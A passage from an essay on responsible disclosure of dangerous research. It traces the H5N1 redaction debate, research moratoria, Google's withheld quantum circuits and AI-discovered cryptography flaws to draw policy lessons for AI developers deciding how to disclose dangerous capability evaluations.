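But the board also had a less reassuring reason for the reversal. Ken Berns, a board member, said in *One Study, Two Paths* that redaction couldn't work because there was no good international system for getting the details to the people who needed them, and no agency was willing to run one. The journals had agreed in principle to redact the papers only if the government created such a system. Without it, redaction would have kept details of the mutations from the health officials who might use them. After voting to publish, the board still called for a way to share sensitive research.

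NSABB had also become involved too late to keep the basic finding secret, because Fouchier had already announced it in Malta. It wrote that officials should deal with such dangers early in the research rather than when a manuscript is ready. An AI developer could do this by deciding, before running a dangerous capability evaluation, who will see the results.

Meanwhile, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, had agreed in January 2012 to stop this kind of research for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, and they ended it as US health officials were finishing rules for funding the work. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, describes a second pause, which began in October 2014 when the US government, after accidents at its laboratories, stopped funding a wider range of experiments. The health department lifted its part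 of that pause only in December 2017. Anyone planning a short delay should therefore allow for a much longer one, especially if it depends on officials writing new rules.

### Disclosing the fact without the method

Computer scientists have since tried a more sophisticated version of what the board first recommended. In March 2026 Google reported that a future quantum computer could break a widely used kind of encryption, which protects most cryptocurrencies, with about a twentieth of the hardware that earlier estimates required. Google withheld the circuits, which are the sequences of operations the computer would carry out, and released a zero-knowledge proof that lets other people verify that the circuits exist without seeing them (Babbush and Neven, 2026, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*).

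The circuits stayed secret for about two months. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) recounts that André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, matched them by combining ideas from the Google team's earlier papers. Gidney, who had found the improvement, thinks such secrets rarely last, because announcing one attracts attention and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. He concluded that researchers should publish openly. A two-month delay would still have been useful if defenders could have fixed the problem in that time, but it mattered little here because nobody yet had a quantum computer large enough to use the circuits.

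A more urgent case followed on 2 December, when the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", but did not say which systems were affected, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). Rumours were already circulating, and the lack of detail caused more confusion. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. Four days after the announcement, OpenAI and Anthropic said that unreleased models had found the weaknesses and that the companies would not publish their methods, according to *OpenAI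 and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026). Both companies plan to switch their own systems by mid-2027.

Withholding the method makes more sense here than it did for bird flu. The owner of a computer system can replace old encryption without knowing how to break it, but a health official looking for dangerous mutations in wild birds has to know what they are. Before removing technical details, a developer should therefore ask whether defenders need them.

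A developer can disclose in stages, choosing who learns the details, how much they learn and when. It can tell officials before the public, or publish a method after defenders have had time to prepare. After each stage, the developer can stop if it learns that disclosing more would be dangerous.

The fact that a capability exists can't be divided up in this way. A developer can tell officials first, but anyone who knows the fact can pass it on in a sentence, without technical skill. The decision to announce it therefore needs the most care, and the developer has to make it before knowing how people will react. OpenAI and Anthropic can still choose when to publish their methods, but attackers now know there are weaknesses to look for.
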